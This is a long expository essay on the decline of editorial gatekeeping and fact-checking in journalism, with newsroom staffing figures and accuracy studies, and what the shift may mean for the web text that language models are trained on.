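# The decline of editorial gatekeeping and its effect on the text that language models learn from

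## What editors did, and how text reaches a training corpus

Editorial gatekeeping means that someone other than the author selects, corrects or rejects text before it is published. Newspapers, magazines and encyclopedias practised it throughout the twentieth century, some far more thoroughly than others, and much of what people read in print had been approved by at least one person whose job included rejecting text. The web let anyone publish without an editor. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write largely from text that crawlers collect from the web, so a change in how people publish may also change what these models learn.

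### The gatekeeper

The term "gatekeeper" comes from research on food. In 1942 the social psychologist Kurt Lewin and a field staff from the State University of Iowa interviewed 107 housewives in a Midwestern town to find out why families eat what they eat. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), Lewin argued that food reaches the table through channels, such as the shop, the garden or home canning, and that at each step a person he called the gatekeeper lets it through or keeps it out. To explain a family's diet, one had to study the gatekeeper's motives and habits of thought. In this town the gatekeeper was nearly always the wife.

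Lewin's last article extended the idea to news, and David Manning White, a journalism teacher who had befriended Lewin at Iowa, looked for a real gatekeeper to study. *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964) describes the one he found, the wire editor of a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000. The editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, chose the national and international stories from the copy that three press agencies sent in. For one week in February 1949 he kept everything he rejected, and at one o'clock each night, after his pages were made up, he wrote on each piece why he had turned it down. He had received about 12,000 column inches and used 1,297, about a tenth.

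White quoted notes such as "He's too Red" and "Never use this", and concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective". But much of it seems to have been more routine, since 640 of the 1,333 reasons Mr. Gates gave came down to lack of space. Reese and Ballinger (2001) report in *The Roots of a Sociology of News* that later studies found he largely reproduced the mix of subjects the agencies had supplied. He marked 18 pieces "B.S." and 16 "Propaganda", but White's table has no entry for a story that Mr. Gates had looked into and found to be false. He selected and cut stories, wrote headlines, and relied on reporters and earlier editors for the facts. A publication can therefore do a lot of selecting and very little verifying.

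### One claim, published twice

A well-staffed magazine did both. Peter Canby, who ran the fact-checking department of *The New Yorker*, gave journalism students a small example in a 2002 lecture. The novelist John le Carré writes that his father ran for Parliament in 1950. Britain held general elections in both 1950 and 1951, so the wrong year would look plausible.

The claim first has to be in a piece that the magazine wants. The writer may propose the piece, or the idea may come from an editors' meeting, as Canby recalls of the 1990s in *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*. If the magazine turns the piece down, the process ends there. Otherwise, an editor works through the structure and argument, and may well ask whether the father's candidacy belongs in the piece.

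The piece then goes to a fact-checker. The checker should be someone who had no hand in the story, because a writer and editor who have spent months on it may misjudge their own sources (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism*, 2018). Alexandra Schwartz told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2020 that the checker underlines every fact on the proof and crosses out each one once it is verified. The checker consults the writer's sources and the department's own, and telephones people who appear in the piece. After a long libel suit over a 1983 profile, *The New Yorker* also began to demand writers' notes, tapes and transcripts. *Discover* magazine, one of the outlets that Borel and colleagues surveyed, allowed up to 25 hours to check a 3,100-word feature.

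A copy editor reads for language and consistency, and would notice if the father stood in 1950 on one page and in 1951 on another. The order of these stages varies, and at many newspapers the copy editor's light check is the only one. The last stage is correction. If the wrong year is published anyway, readers write in and the magazine prints a note. Canby called the mistakes "inevitable and constant", and the published text of the lecture ends with a correction changing "world" to "war".

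The procedure could also go wrong in ways that more checking would not have prevented. *The Rise and Fall of Facts* (2019), a short history of the practice, has a story about *Time*, which set up the first research department of this kind in 1923. For a profile of the management writer Peter Drucker, a checker asked him what sort of dog he owned. Drucker had a lame, half-blind beagle and answered drily that it was a hunting dog. The profile's writer then described it as a ferocious German Shepherd.

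Now suppose that someone who read le Carré years ago mentions the father on a personal website and misremembers the year as 1951. The claim is public at once, though nobody commissioned it or asked where it came from. A reader who knows better can email the author, who may correct the page, ignore the email, or never see it. If a historian of British elections had looked up the year and got it right, the page would look much the same.

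In *Broadcast Institutions, Community Values* (2002), the internet writer Clay Shirky described this change as a reversal of order, from "filter, then publish" in broadcasting to "publish, then filter" in online communities. He compared online communities to a dinner party, where guests do not submit their remarks to the hosts for approval before speaking. The blog post *Broadcasting vs. community* quotes this comparison.

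Search engines, forum votes and Wikipedia's rules took over parts of the editor's work. Search engines rank pages partly by the links they receive from other sites, treating each link as a sort of recommendation. Users of forums such as Reddit vote posts up or down. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, but its rules require contested statements to have a reliable published source, and any other editor may delete a statement that lacks one. Wikipedia therefore relies on publishers who still do some gatekeeping. Links and votes reflect attention and approval, and a false claim can attract plenty of both.

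These later filters also work mostly by changing what people see. An editor who refused an article kept it out of print, but a page that a search engine ranks four-hundredth stays online, where a program that collects pages by following links can pick it up.

### From a web page to a model

Such a program is a crawler, and the best-known public collection of its kind is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put it at around 250 billion pages gathered since 2008, with another three to five billion arriving every month, as of November 2023. Suppose the page with the wrong year is among them. It then goes through roughly these steps, though developers differ in the order and the details:

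1. **Text extraction.** Software strips out code, menus and advertisements and keeps what looks like running text.
2. **Deduplication.** Other software removes copies and near-copies. If fifty sites have pasted the same paragraph about le Carré's father, perhaps one copy survives. If fifty people have reworded it, all fifty versions may stay.
3. **Quality filtering.** A rule or a classifier decides which documents to keep. One typical design estimates how likely a document is to be a Wikipedia article and drops everything below a threshold. Changing 1950 to 1951 would hardly move that score.
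4. **Mixing.** The developer decides how often to repeat each source. The weights often apply to whole categories, one for web text and another for books, so a careful page and a careless one get the same treatment.

The text that remains is the pretraining corpus, from which the model first learns. Albalak and colleagues describe the whole process as a function that takes raw data and returns the dataset that produces the best-scoring model on some objective. They list five common objectives: better model performance, more efficient use of data, more efficient selection, clean evaluation (keeping test questions out of the training data), and less bias and toxicity. Factual accuracy is not listed separately, though it might improve along with performance if the performance tests reward it.

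The training itself is a guessing exercise. Software cuts each document into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and the model has to assign a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. Its penalty, or loss, on a document is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually comes next. The model pays little when it gave that token a high probability and a lot when it gave it a low one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the total down.

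Suppose ten documents in the corpus contain the words "his father ran for Parliament in", and that seven continue with 1950, the correct year, and three with 1951. If each year is a single token, and the model gives 1950 a probability of p and 1951 the rest, the average loss at that point is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.7. The model with the lowest loss therefore gives the wrong year a probability of 30 percent. If the counts were reversed, it would give the wrong year 70 percent, and its loss would be just as low. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts the next token in the document, whether or not the document is accurate.

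Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true, but a model can still learn indirectly to give true answers. Correct reports of an event agree with each other, while mistaken ones often differ, so the right answer may be the most common one. A capable model can also use the surrounding words. If 1950 tends to appear in text that reads like a magazine profile and 1951 in text that reads like a hurried blog, the model can learn to give different answers in the two settings. Developers train models further after pretraining and can reward true answers at that stage.

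### Accurate text and well-conducted text

Fact-checkers were concerned with reliability and editors with normative quality, which is slightly different. Reliability is how often the factual claims in a text or source are true. Normative quality is the standard of reasoning, evidence, language and conduct that a text presents to its reader. The two are easy to confuse because they often go together.

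A comment thread can be reliable without having normative quality. John Timmer, the science editor of the technology site *Ars Technica*, told Borel and colleagues that its readers often know the science well and catch mistakes in articles, but that comments without a moderator "will turn into a cesspool". A commenter who writes that only a moron could think le Carré's father stood in 1951 is right about the year, but the comment is a terrible example of how to correct somebody.

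The reverse case can come from the most respectable publishers. In 1878 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* carried an article on the ether by James Clerk Maxwell, the leading physicist of the day. Maxwell weighed the evidence patiently and concluded that a material substance fills the space between the stars and carries light. Physicists later abandoned the idea. A fact-checker of the time would have passed the article despite its false central claim, but a student could still learn from it how to argue from evidence.

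A language model trained on either text learns from its tone as well as its claims. The comment would help the model get the date of an election right, but it would not help the model write politely.

### Edited and unedited, in print and online

Some printed text was never checked, and some text on the web is. Early newspaper printers sold more opinion and polemic than fact. Book publishers have never made fact-checking part of their editing, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and authors who want it often pay for it themselves. Publishers Weekly's *How Book Publishers Can Combat Misinformation* (2024) also found that publishers mostly leave accuracy to the author.

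Some online publishers do a good deal of fact-checking. Borel and colleagues surveyed editors at 79 outlets that cover science, and 68 percent of digital publications reported a formal fact-check, compared with 66 percent of print ones. Both figures may be too high, because the editors were describing their own practice and the outlets chose whether to answer. The interviews suggested that checking depended more on whether a piece was a long feature or quick news than on whether it appeared in print or online.

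In training data, too, "books" and "web text" are poor stand-ins for "edited" and "unedited", so a count of either is an unreliable measure of how much text was edited. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, point out that BERT, an early and influential language model from Google, learned partly from a collection of 7,185 self-published novels. They also examined OpenWebText, a public imitation of the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2. Its makers collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, yet its two largest sources were the BBC and *The Guardian*.

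### Four claims in a chain

The idea that the decline of editing has affected language models consists of four claims, each of which needs evidence of its own:

1. Less text is now checked before publication.
2. Unchecked text is less reliable.
3. Training corpora contain a great deal of it.
4. Models learn different facts, standards and habits of trust as a result.

A decline in editorial gatekeeping can mean that less editing is done or that a smaller share of text is edited. Newspapers have cut their copy desks, which reduces the amount of editing. But the share would have fallen even if every copy editor had stayed, because the web added so much text that no editor saw. A model learns from the mix of text in its corpus, so the edited share of that corpus matters more than the number of jobs lost.

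The second is difficult to assess because the effect of checking is hard to separate from the effects of everything that comes with it. A magazine that can afford fact-checkers can usually afford good reporters as well, so its articles might be more accurate than a blog's even without the checkers. The third depends on what the filters remove. A filter that favors text resembling Wikipedia or the news may restore some of the balance, or it may only favor a certain style.

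The fourth claim is the hardest to establish, and it could fail even if the other three are true. Scattered errors might cancel out across billions of documents. A model might also learn to tell careful sources from careless ones, so that a large amount of bad text would do less harm than expected. Or it might learn the errors and bad habits in that text and repeat them in the even, confident prose of an edited magazine.

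## Counts of copy editors and fact-checkers

The usual evidence that publishers check less than they used to is the fall in the number of copy editors at American daily newspapers. The American Society of News Editors, a professional association, had surveyed newsrooms since 1978, mainly to see how many minority journalists they employed. It counted 10,676 copy editors in 2002 and 5,675 in 2012, a loss of nearly half. Over the same decade, reporting jobs fell by only 26 percent and supervisors' jobs by 24 percent, according to Poynter, a nonprofit journalism institute.

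### A category that kept changing

Some of that fall may come from relabeling. Poynter amended its post to say that the copy editor category also included layout editors and online producers. Tables on the American Press Institute's website show that the category began including online producers in 2007 and changed again in 2012.

Splitting a combined job category can look like a loss of copy editors. The American Press Institute's *How were journalists of color represented across different newsroom roles?* lists 363 Black journalists in the combined category in 2011. The next table lists 251 Black copy editors and, on a separate line, 111 Black producers and designers, for a total of 362. The group had shrunk by one person, but anyone who compared 363 with 251 would think nearly a third of the copy editors had gone.

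The 2012 figure of 5,675 was probably affected in the same way. The American Press Institute's *How many men and women were in each newsroom job over time?* gives 6,967 copy and layout editors for 2015, an increase of 1,292 even though newspapers were still losing staff. If the 2002 and 2015 categories are roughly the same, the number of these editors fell by 35 percent between those years, which is still a heavy loss but perhaps no heavier than the loss of reporters.

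The counts were also partly estimates. For the American Society of News Editors' *2012 census* (2012), 985 of 1,386 dailies replied, and the society projected the rest from papers of similar circulation. By 2015 the response rate had dropped to 43.8 percent, and some editors complained that they did not know whether or how to count a web producer, as Poynter (2015) reported. Newspaper chains were moving copy editing out of newsrooms into central hubs. All ten hubs the society surveyed replied, but it was less sure that it had found every hub. A copy editor who moved to a hub could therefore drop out of the census while still editing the same newspaper.

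In 2016 the society stopped estimating total newsroom jobs and began phasing out its figures for each type of job. It called such estimates "impractical and error-prone". Adam Maksl, the academic who ran the survey, told Poynter (2016) that the old totals "were always just an approximation".

### Government figures

For later years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2006 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* breaks down the staff of American newspaper publishers by occupation, and the Bureau published a similar breakdown for May 2023.

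| Jobs at US newspaper publishers | May 2006 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 31,230 | 14,670 | −53% |
| Reporters and news analysts | 37,680 | 15,250 | −60% |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 1,820 | 600 | −67% |
| All occupations | 365,460 | 98,960 | −73% |

The bureau does not count copy editors separately, so "editors" covers everyone from the copy desk upward. The number of editors held up slightly better than the number of reporters, with about 83 editors for every 100 reporters in 2006 and 96 in 2023. This counts against the view that newspapers cut editing to save reporting. They may still have cut copy editing, if they let copy editors go and kept the editors who assign stories, but these categories are too broad to tell.

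Proofreaders, who mark typographical and grammatical mistakes, did worse than either group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 25,310 of them across all industries in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and 5,490 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. Neither figure includes people whose main job is editing copy. The newspaper figures leave out self-employed freelancers, according to the bureau's *Special edition of BLS data for Newspaper Week* (2024). If a newspaper dismisses a copy editor and rehires her as a freelancer, the bureau records a lost job.

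Newspapers have kept cutting jobs since 2023. Newspaper publishing had 412,900 jobs in 2002, 241,400 in 2012 and 82,200 in 2025, including press operators and advertising staff, according to *Employment for Information* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. In September 2026 the McClatchy chain announced layoffs across its 30 newspapers. Its *Idaho Statesman* went from 18 reporters to eight and from four editors to one, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*.

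### Two copy desks

Figures from single newspapers are easier to interpret, because somebody who worked there usually explained them. The ombudsman of *The Washington Post* wrote that it had about 75 full-time copy editors in early 2005 and 43 in mid-2008. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Copy Editing Equation* (2009), which quotes him, points out that copy editors who used to handle a print edition now also had breaking news for the website and blogs. The time available for each story therefore probably fell by more than the staff did. However, the count of full-time staff leaves out some copy editors the *Post* rehired on contract and the extra shifts it gave part-timers.

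The *Post* made far larger cuts in February 2026, when it dismissed about a third of its staff and said it would merge its digital and print editing desks, according to Bloomberg's *Washington Post Cuts to Eliminate Sports, Book Sections* (2026). The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026) puts the loss at nearly half the newsroom.

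*The New York Times* abolished its separate copy desk in 2017. The desk's 109 copy editors had to apply for new jobs, and they expected only 50 to 55 of them to remain, according to a protest letter that Poynter (2017) printed in full. The copy editors also believed that the phrase "low-value editing" in an internal report referred to their work.

Joe Kahn, then the managing editor, defended the plan in an interview with Poynter (2017). He said much of the old desk's routine came from print, such as fitting headlines and stories to the space on a page at fixed hours. The editors who already handled a story would now polish it too, and a print hub would handle tasks specific to the print edition. Kahn acknowledged that fewer people would work on each story on average, but said "we are not doing away with copy editing". The *Times* would still have one text editor for every 1.3 reporters, which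 he thought was among the highest ratios in the industry.

David Sullivan, an editor in Philadelphia and an officer of the copy editors' professional society, agreed that the old system was probably too expensive, but he worried about losing the editor who comes to a story knowing nothing about how it was made. Someone who has worked on a piece since the first draft knows what the reporter meant, and may not notice when a sentence means something else. Kahn's ratio does not address this concern, because a newspaper could keep all its editors and still lose the independent reading by having the same person see each story through from start to finish.

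Most of the hundred or more editors who applied for the new posts got one, though a "significant number" did not, according to a memo quoted by Poynter (2017). Vento reports in *As copy desks vanish, 'the stakes are higher' for newsrooms* that the *Times* set up a "flex" desk for style and standards two years later, that *The Texas Tribune* laid off its whole copy desk in August 2023, and that the *Los Angeles Times* kept a traditional one. Some papers that had abolished their copy desks in an earlier experiment soon began to rebuild them because too many mistakes were getting into print, a story Poynter (2017) retold as a warning to the *Times*.

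### Checkers at magazines

Newspapers seldom employed fact-checkers like those at *The New Yorker*, so newspaper figures don't cover the most thorough kind of checking. The evidence for magazines is patchier. In 1996 *Newsweek* offered its fact-checkers a buyout or a new job as "reporter-researchers", who would check parts of stories and also do reporting. That year *Time* began to check fewer stories and rely more on its writers, but it kept some fact-checkers.

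Craig Silverman, a journalist who specialized in media errors, mistakenly wrote in a 2007 book that *Time* had closed its research department. He repeated the error in a 2012 Poynter post about *Newsweek*'s lack of fact-checkers, and then had to publish a correction.

A few months after making its change, *Newsweek* told parents in a special issue that five-month-old babies could safely feed themselves zwieback and chunks of raw carrot. Babies can choke on both, and the magazine recalled several hundred thousand copies. A fact-checker might well have caught the mistake, but the magazine's spokesperson said a copy editor had introduced it while working on two articles at once.

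The survey by Borel and colleagues gives a wider view, though only of science coverage. They approached 247 outlets, most of them American, and editors at 79 replied. Dedicated fact-checkers did the checking at 34 percent of these 79 outlets, and copy editors did it at 15 percent. Nearly all the others left the checking to the writers, the editors or both.

Borel and colleagues describe two main systems. In the "magazine" model, an outsider checks the piece line by line, as at *The New Yorker*. In the "newspaper" model, the reporter is responsible for the facts, editors query anything doubtful, and a copy editor may confirm names and dates. Many editors who worked this way called it a "sniff test" or a "gut check". It can catch a claim that sounds wrong, but not a plausible error such as the wrong election year for le Carré's father.

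The questionnaire did not measure how many outlets used each model, but the interviews give a rough count. Borel and colleagues name 13 outlets that mainly followed the magazine model and 16 that mainly followed the newspaper model. Another nine used a hybrid, fully checking complex or legally risky features and lightly checking short items. These counts cover only outlets whose editors gave interviews, so they are not a reliable guide to the whole field.

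Several publications checked their print magazines more carefully than their websites. *Smithsonian* and *Sierra* used the magazine model in print and the newspaper model for stories that appeared only online. Training data crawled from such a site therefore includes the lightly checked stories under the same respected name. Of the outlets surveyed, 39 percent published aggregated stories, which are assembled from other outlets' reporting, and about half of those outlets did not check them at all.

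Borel and colleagues ran the survey only once, so it cannot show a decline. They thought support for fact-checking had been weakening for years, but described their evidence for this as anecdotal.

### Outlets that check other people's claims

While newspapers were losing copy editors, the number of fact-checking outlets, such as PolitiFact and Snopes, was growing fast. These outlets publish verdicts on claims that other people have already made in public. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked them since 2014, counted about 180 at the end of 2016. The number peaked at 464 in 2024 and was down to 437 on June 1, 2026, according to *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026). In 2025, only ten opened and more than 30 stopped publishing. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column that year, after almost two decades, when its longtime writer took a buyout.

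The lab adds older projects to past years as it discovers them, so its totals change a little from one census to the next. It also counts a single newspaper column and a large independent organization as one project each, so the total is a poor measure of how much fact-checking is done.

The *State of the Fact-Checkers Report*, from Poynter's International Fact-Checking Network, is based on responses from 141 fact-checking organizations in 71 countries, more than three quarters of those that have signed the network's code of principles. Most had ten or fewer full-time employees. Seventy-six percent called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis. In 2025, 38.3 percent cut full-time staff, while 23.4 percent added some. The real position may be worse, since organizations that had already closed were unlikely to respond.

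Much of the trouble comes from dependence on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and pays outside organizations to check posts on its platforms. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end this program in the United States, though the program continued in other countries. Meta's money made up an average of 45.5 percent of the organizations' revenue in 2024 and 34.3 percent in 2025. Even so, 62 percent of the organizations said that their audience had grown. Jacobson (2026) reports in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that Angie Drobnic Holan, the network's director, also blamed AI-generated summaries for undercutting fact-checkers' business.

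### Why the two histories do not add up to one

The number of copy editors at American newspapers fell by thousands, while the number of fact-checking organizations across 116 countries rose by hundreds. Because one figure counts people in one country and the other counts organizations in many, they cannot show whether checking moved from before publication to after it. More importantly, the two kinds of checking affect a model's training text differently. A copy editor changes a text before it is published, while a fact-checking outlet usually leaves the original in place and publishes a second text about it.

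Seven of the ten documents about le Carré's father had the right year and three had the wrong one, so the model gave the wrong year a probability of 30 percent. If a copy editor had corrected one of the three before publication, that probability would have been 20 percent.

Suppose all three errors are published and a fact-checking outlet writes an article about them. If the article contains only the sentence with the right year, the split is eight to three and the probability of the wrong year is 27 percent. But it is hard to rebut a claim without repeating it. If the article also quotes the sentence with the wrong year, the split is eight to four and the probability rises to 33 percent, which is higher than if nobody had checked anything.

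This arithmetic assumes a model that ignores the surrounding words. A better model could learn that a sentence quoted under the heading "False" is usually untrue, and the article would then be useful training text. It might even teach the model something that a copy editor's correction cannot, because it uses evidence to explain why the claim is wrong, while the published text doesn't show why a copy editor changed 1951 to 1950.

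Copy editors and fact-checkers also deal with different mistakes. Copy editors, where a publication has them, read dull stories as well as important ones. Fact-checking outlets choose their subjects, and in 2025 the most common were social issues, elections and public health. Only 40.1 percent of the organizations in the network's survey checked any historical claims that year, down from 59.9 percent in 2024. These outlets are unlikely to check the election record of a novelist's father, so if the copy editor misses that mistake, it will probably stay online.

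### From jobs to errors

A fall in the number of copy editors and fact-checkers does not by itself show that published text has become less accurate. The number of errors in a published article is the number the writer made, minus those that editors caught, plus any that editors added, as at *Newsweek*. A head count measures none of these. Any newsroom census would have counted White's Mr. Gates as an editor, although he relied on other people for the facts.

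The effect of losing an editor also depends on what work that editor did. Ken Doctor, a media consultant, told Poynter in 2017 that computers could now flag spelling mistakes and plagiarism that once needed a human editor. A newspaper that automated only that work might print no more errors than before, while another that cut the same number of jobs might lose the only person who checked names and dates.

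Even when errors rise after a cut, the loss of copy editors may not be the only cause. At *The Washington Post* and the *Orlando Sentinel*, the staff member who handled readers' complaints reported more mistakes after the copy desk shrank. But newspapers were also losing reporters in those years and expecting the rest to write more, and hurried reporters make more mistakes.

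## Measurements of error in edited and unedited text

Researchers have measured errors in American newspapers since the 1930s, mostly at papers with copy desks, and have typically found at least one in about half of the articles. Since edited text also contains errors, the second claim in the chain depends on whether text with less editing, or none, contains more of them, and how many more.

### Asking the people in the story

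In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 articles from three Minneapolis dailies and mailed each one to a person named in it, asking them to report any mistakes. He wanted to test the common complaint that "the newspaper is always wrong", according to *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019). Of the 591 articles in his results, 46 percent had at least one error.

Later researchers copied this method, the accuracy survey, because it is simple. People usually know how to spell their own names, what their jobs are and what they told the reporter. Scott Maier, a former reporter who teaches journalism at the University of Oregon, collected the results in a 2005 paper, and Jonathan Stray reproduces them in a blog post on news accuracy:

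| Researcher and year | Stories with errors | Errors per story | Stories returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley, 1936 | 46% | 0.77 | 591 |
| Brown, 1965 | 41% | 0.86 | 143 |
| Berry, 1967 | 54% | 1.52 | 270 |
| Blankenburg, 1968 | 60% | 1.17 | 332 |
| Marshall, 1974 | 52% | 1.12 | 267 |
| Tillinghast, 1980 | 47% | 0.91 | 270 |
| Maier, 1999 | 55% | 1.13 | 286 |
| Maier and Meyer, 2005 | 61% | 1.36 | 3,287 |

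The last survey is by far the largest. Maier and his colleague Philip Meyer sent out 4,800 local stories from 14 papers, including the *Miami Herald* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, and received responses for 68 percent of them.

The surveys give no good reason to think that newspapers became much less accurate between 1936 and 2005. *More errors in US newspapers* (2006), an article in the Swiss daily *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, took the rise from 46 to 61 percent as a sign that American journalists were making more factual errors, but the 61 percent also includes subjective errors. A factual error is a wrong name, date, number or quotation. A subjective error is something the source considers misleading even if the facts are right, for instance because the reporter left something out or sensationalized the story. Researchers began to separate the two only in 1967. In Maier's survey, 48 percent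 of the stories had a factual error, which is close to Charnley's 46 percent. The comparison is rough because the most common errors in Charnley's survey were errors of "meaning".

The errors were also mostly small. According to *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012), 21 percent of the American stories had a misquotation, 15 percent an inaccurate headline and 13 percent a wrong number. Only 2.2 percent had a wrong date, the kind of mistake in the le Carré example. Sources rated the factual errors an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

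A survey of this kind counts stories that contain errors, but reliability depends on the share of claims that are correct. In a related study of ten newspapers, sources found 2,615 factual errors in about 2,500 stories, or roughly one per story. If a typical story makes 40 checkable claims, which is only a guess, 97 or 98 percent of the claims were correct.

### Who decides what is an error

The sources who mark the errors may be wrong themselves, or may have something to gain. A politician who regrets a remark can call it a misquotation, and the researcher usually has no recording to check. William Tillinghast showed sources' complaints to the reporters who had written the stories, and the reporters, especially the younger ones, often insisted they had been right. He concluded that much of the supposed error was "a difference of opinion". William Blankenburg found that sources were less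 critical of reporters they knew personally, so a small-town paper might look more accurate than it is.

The survey also misses errors that the source cannot notice. Suppose a newspaper article about British elections quotes a pollster and wrongly mentions in passing that le Carré's father stood for Parliament in 1951. The pollster will check her own quotation but may know nothing about le Carré's father.

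Some researchers have proposed checking stories against official records instead, but most of what a news story contains has no official record. Porlezza and colleagues report that an Irish team that surveyed sources in 2009 also fact-checked 54 newspaper items itself and found errors in 29, or 54 percent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that sources are not simply inventing complaints. Only 3.4 percent of the 134 sources who replied to the survey rated the errors they found as serious or very serious.

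### No comparable survey since the cuts

At least two full-time editors traditionally read an American newspaper story before publication, so the 48 percent is the share of stories that still had a factual error after editing. It doesn't measure how many errors the editors removed, which could have been nine for every one they missed or hardly any.

Maier's survey also came before most of the job losses. In 2009 he wrote in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that researchers had not yet assessed how staff cuts and round-the-clock publishing had affected accuracy. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey on a similar scale since.

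The research since 2015 is narrower. In 2018 News Co/Lab, a project at Arizona State University, worked with three American newspapers to survey people those papers had quoted. Only 51 took part, and 43 percent said that the paper had never been wrong in quoting or citing them. The question covered all of a person's dealings with the paper, so the answers can't give an error rate per article. *Just How Accurate Are American News Media* compares newspapers' budget coverage with actual government spending and finds considerable variation between outlets. In August 2025, 42 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they often or extremely often came across news they thought was inaccurate, but that answer reflects distrust as well as error.

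Brautović, Buratović Maštrapa and John (2020), in *Accuracy in Online Media*, followed a single story across 107 websites. A whisky that the supermarket chain Lidl sold for £13.49 had won one category of an industry award. Of the articles about it, 69 percent contained errors, mainly because writers had relied on secondary sources. The researchers chose this story because many outlets had got it wrong, so the 69 percent is not an estimate of how often online news is wrong. The study shows how one mistake can spread to dozens of sites in different words, and deduplication might not remove these versions.

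The older surveys covered printed stories, while crawlers collect what newspapers put online. In 2009, when many newspapers still had large copy desks, John Russial surveyed 155 American newspapers and found that only half always copy-edited their online stories. Among papers with a circulation above 100,000, a quarter never did. Only a third of editors said they had blogs copy-edited. Russial didn't measure whether online stories contained more mistakes than printed ones.

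### Corrections

Maier also studied how often ten newspapers corrected their errors. Sources had found factual errors in 1,220 of the papers' stories. The papers printed corrections for 23, or just under 2 percent, and no paper corrected more than 4.2 percent, according to Slate. Most sources had never complained, because the error seemed too trivial or they thought a correction would do no good. But 130 sources said they had asked for a correction, and only four got one.

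At these papers, readers' letters and printed notes removed almost none of the errors that the copy desk had missed. A training corpus that includes the papers' archives will include nearly all of those errors.

With rates this low, the number of corrections depends mostly on how willing a publication is to print them. *The New York Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate's columnist attributed the increase to the paper's practice of inviting complaints by email and on a toll-free number. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy in 2008, its corrections page had nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years.

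### When copy editing moves elsewhere

The most direct test of copy editing relies on this doubtful measure, the number of corrections a paper prints. In *Outsourced credibility?* (2016), Justin Martin and Ralph Martins of Northwestern University in Qatar studied five daily papers that had moved copy editing out of the newsroom. The *Toronto Star* had hired an outside company, while the *Hartford Courant*, the Raleigh *News & Observer*, the *Winston-Salem Journal* and the Newport News *Daily Press* had handed the work to their parent companies. Martin and Martins counted the corrections each paper printed in the year before the move and the year after.

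Corrections rose in Raleigh, fell in Newport News and stayed about the same at the other three papers, according to the American Press Institute. The types of correction hardly changed, though one might expect a distant editor to miss local names and facts. Across all five papers, corrections of quantities and arithmetic fell from 312 to 259, and corrections of times and dates rose from 151 to 178.

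None of the papers seems to have changed its corrections policy during the move, which makes the comparison fairer. But even a small, informal change would make it unreliable. Suppose a paper normally corrects 2 percent of its flawed stories. If its staff become slightly more willing to publish corrections and correct 3 percent, the number of corrections rises by half although the paper is no less accurate. If the number of flawed stories rises by a fifth while the correction rate falls to 1.7 percent, the number of corrections hardly changes.

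The bigger problem is that these newspapers moved their copy editing to another office rather than abolishing it. The results therefore can't show what happens when nobody edits a story, though they suggest that a copy editor can work from elsewhere without doing obvious harm.

Fred Vultee of Wayne State University found that readers can tell when an article has not been carefully edited, according to the American Press Institute's *The value of copy editing*. However, he measured readers' impressions, and an article with clumsy sentences can still have all its facts right.

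### Newspapers without separate editors

American newspapers had separate editors, while reporters at European papers tended to review each other's work. Porlezza and colleagues used Maier's method to measure errors in five Swiss regional dailies. They sent 1,000 articles to people quoted in them and got half of them back. Sources found factual errors in 60 percent of the Swiss stories, against 48 percent of the American ones.

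In 2012 Porlezza and colleagues offered this as one of several possible explanations, but by 2019 Porlezza, writing alone, was describing it as the main one. The original caution seems wiser. Swiss sources may simply have been stricter, since they reported more errors but rated them as less severe, at 2.5 on average against 2.8. Fewer of them also replied, and if people who had spotted a mistake were more likely to reply, the Swiss rate would be overstated. In the same study, the Italian rate was 52 percent, but only 15 percent of the Italian questionnaires came back.

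The types of error partly support the editing explanation. People's names, which an editor can often check in a minute, were wrong in 8 percent of Swiss stories and 3.4 percent of American ones. Sources considered 27 percent of Swiss headlines inaccurate, compared with 15 percent of American ones. Copy editors usually wrote the headlines at American papers, and papers that abolished their copy desks in the 1990s found that their headlines got worse, according to Poynter. Wrong numbers, which are harder to spot without going back to the source, were about equally common in both countries.

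### Wikipedia and Britannica

*Britannica*'s editors edit articles before publication, while Wikipedia's volunteers mostly edit them afterward. In 2005 the journal *Nature* took entries on the same scientific subjects from both websites and sent each pair to an expert, without saying which entry came from which site. Jim Giles reported the results in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005).

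The experts returned 42 usable reviews. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misunderstandings of important concepts. They also listed 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia (about 3.9 per entry) and 123 in *Britannica* (about 2.9 per entry).

*Britannica* replied in 2006 with a long rebuttal called *Fatally Flawed*. It pointed out that even by *Nature*'s count, Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies, too many for the two to be called equals. It also objected to the texts *Nature* had given the experts. For the entry on lipids, *Nature* had sent only a 350-word introduction to an article of about 6,000 words, and the reviewer faulted it for omissions. Some of the other texts came from *Britannica*'s yearbook or its encyclopedia for students. *Nature* also had not checked whether the experts' criticisms were correct.

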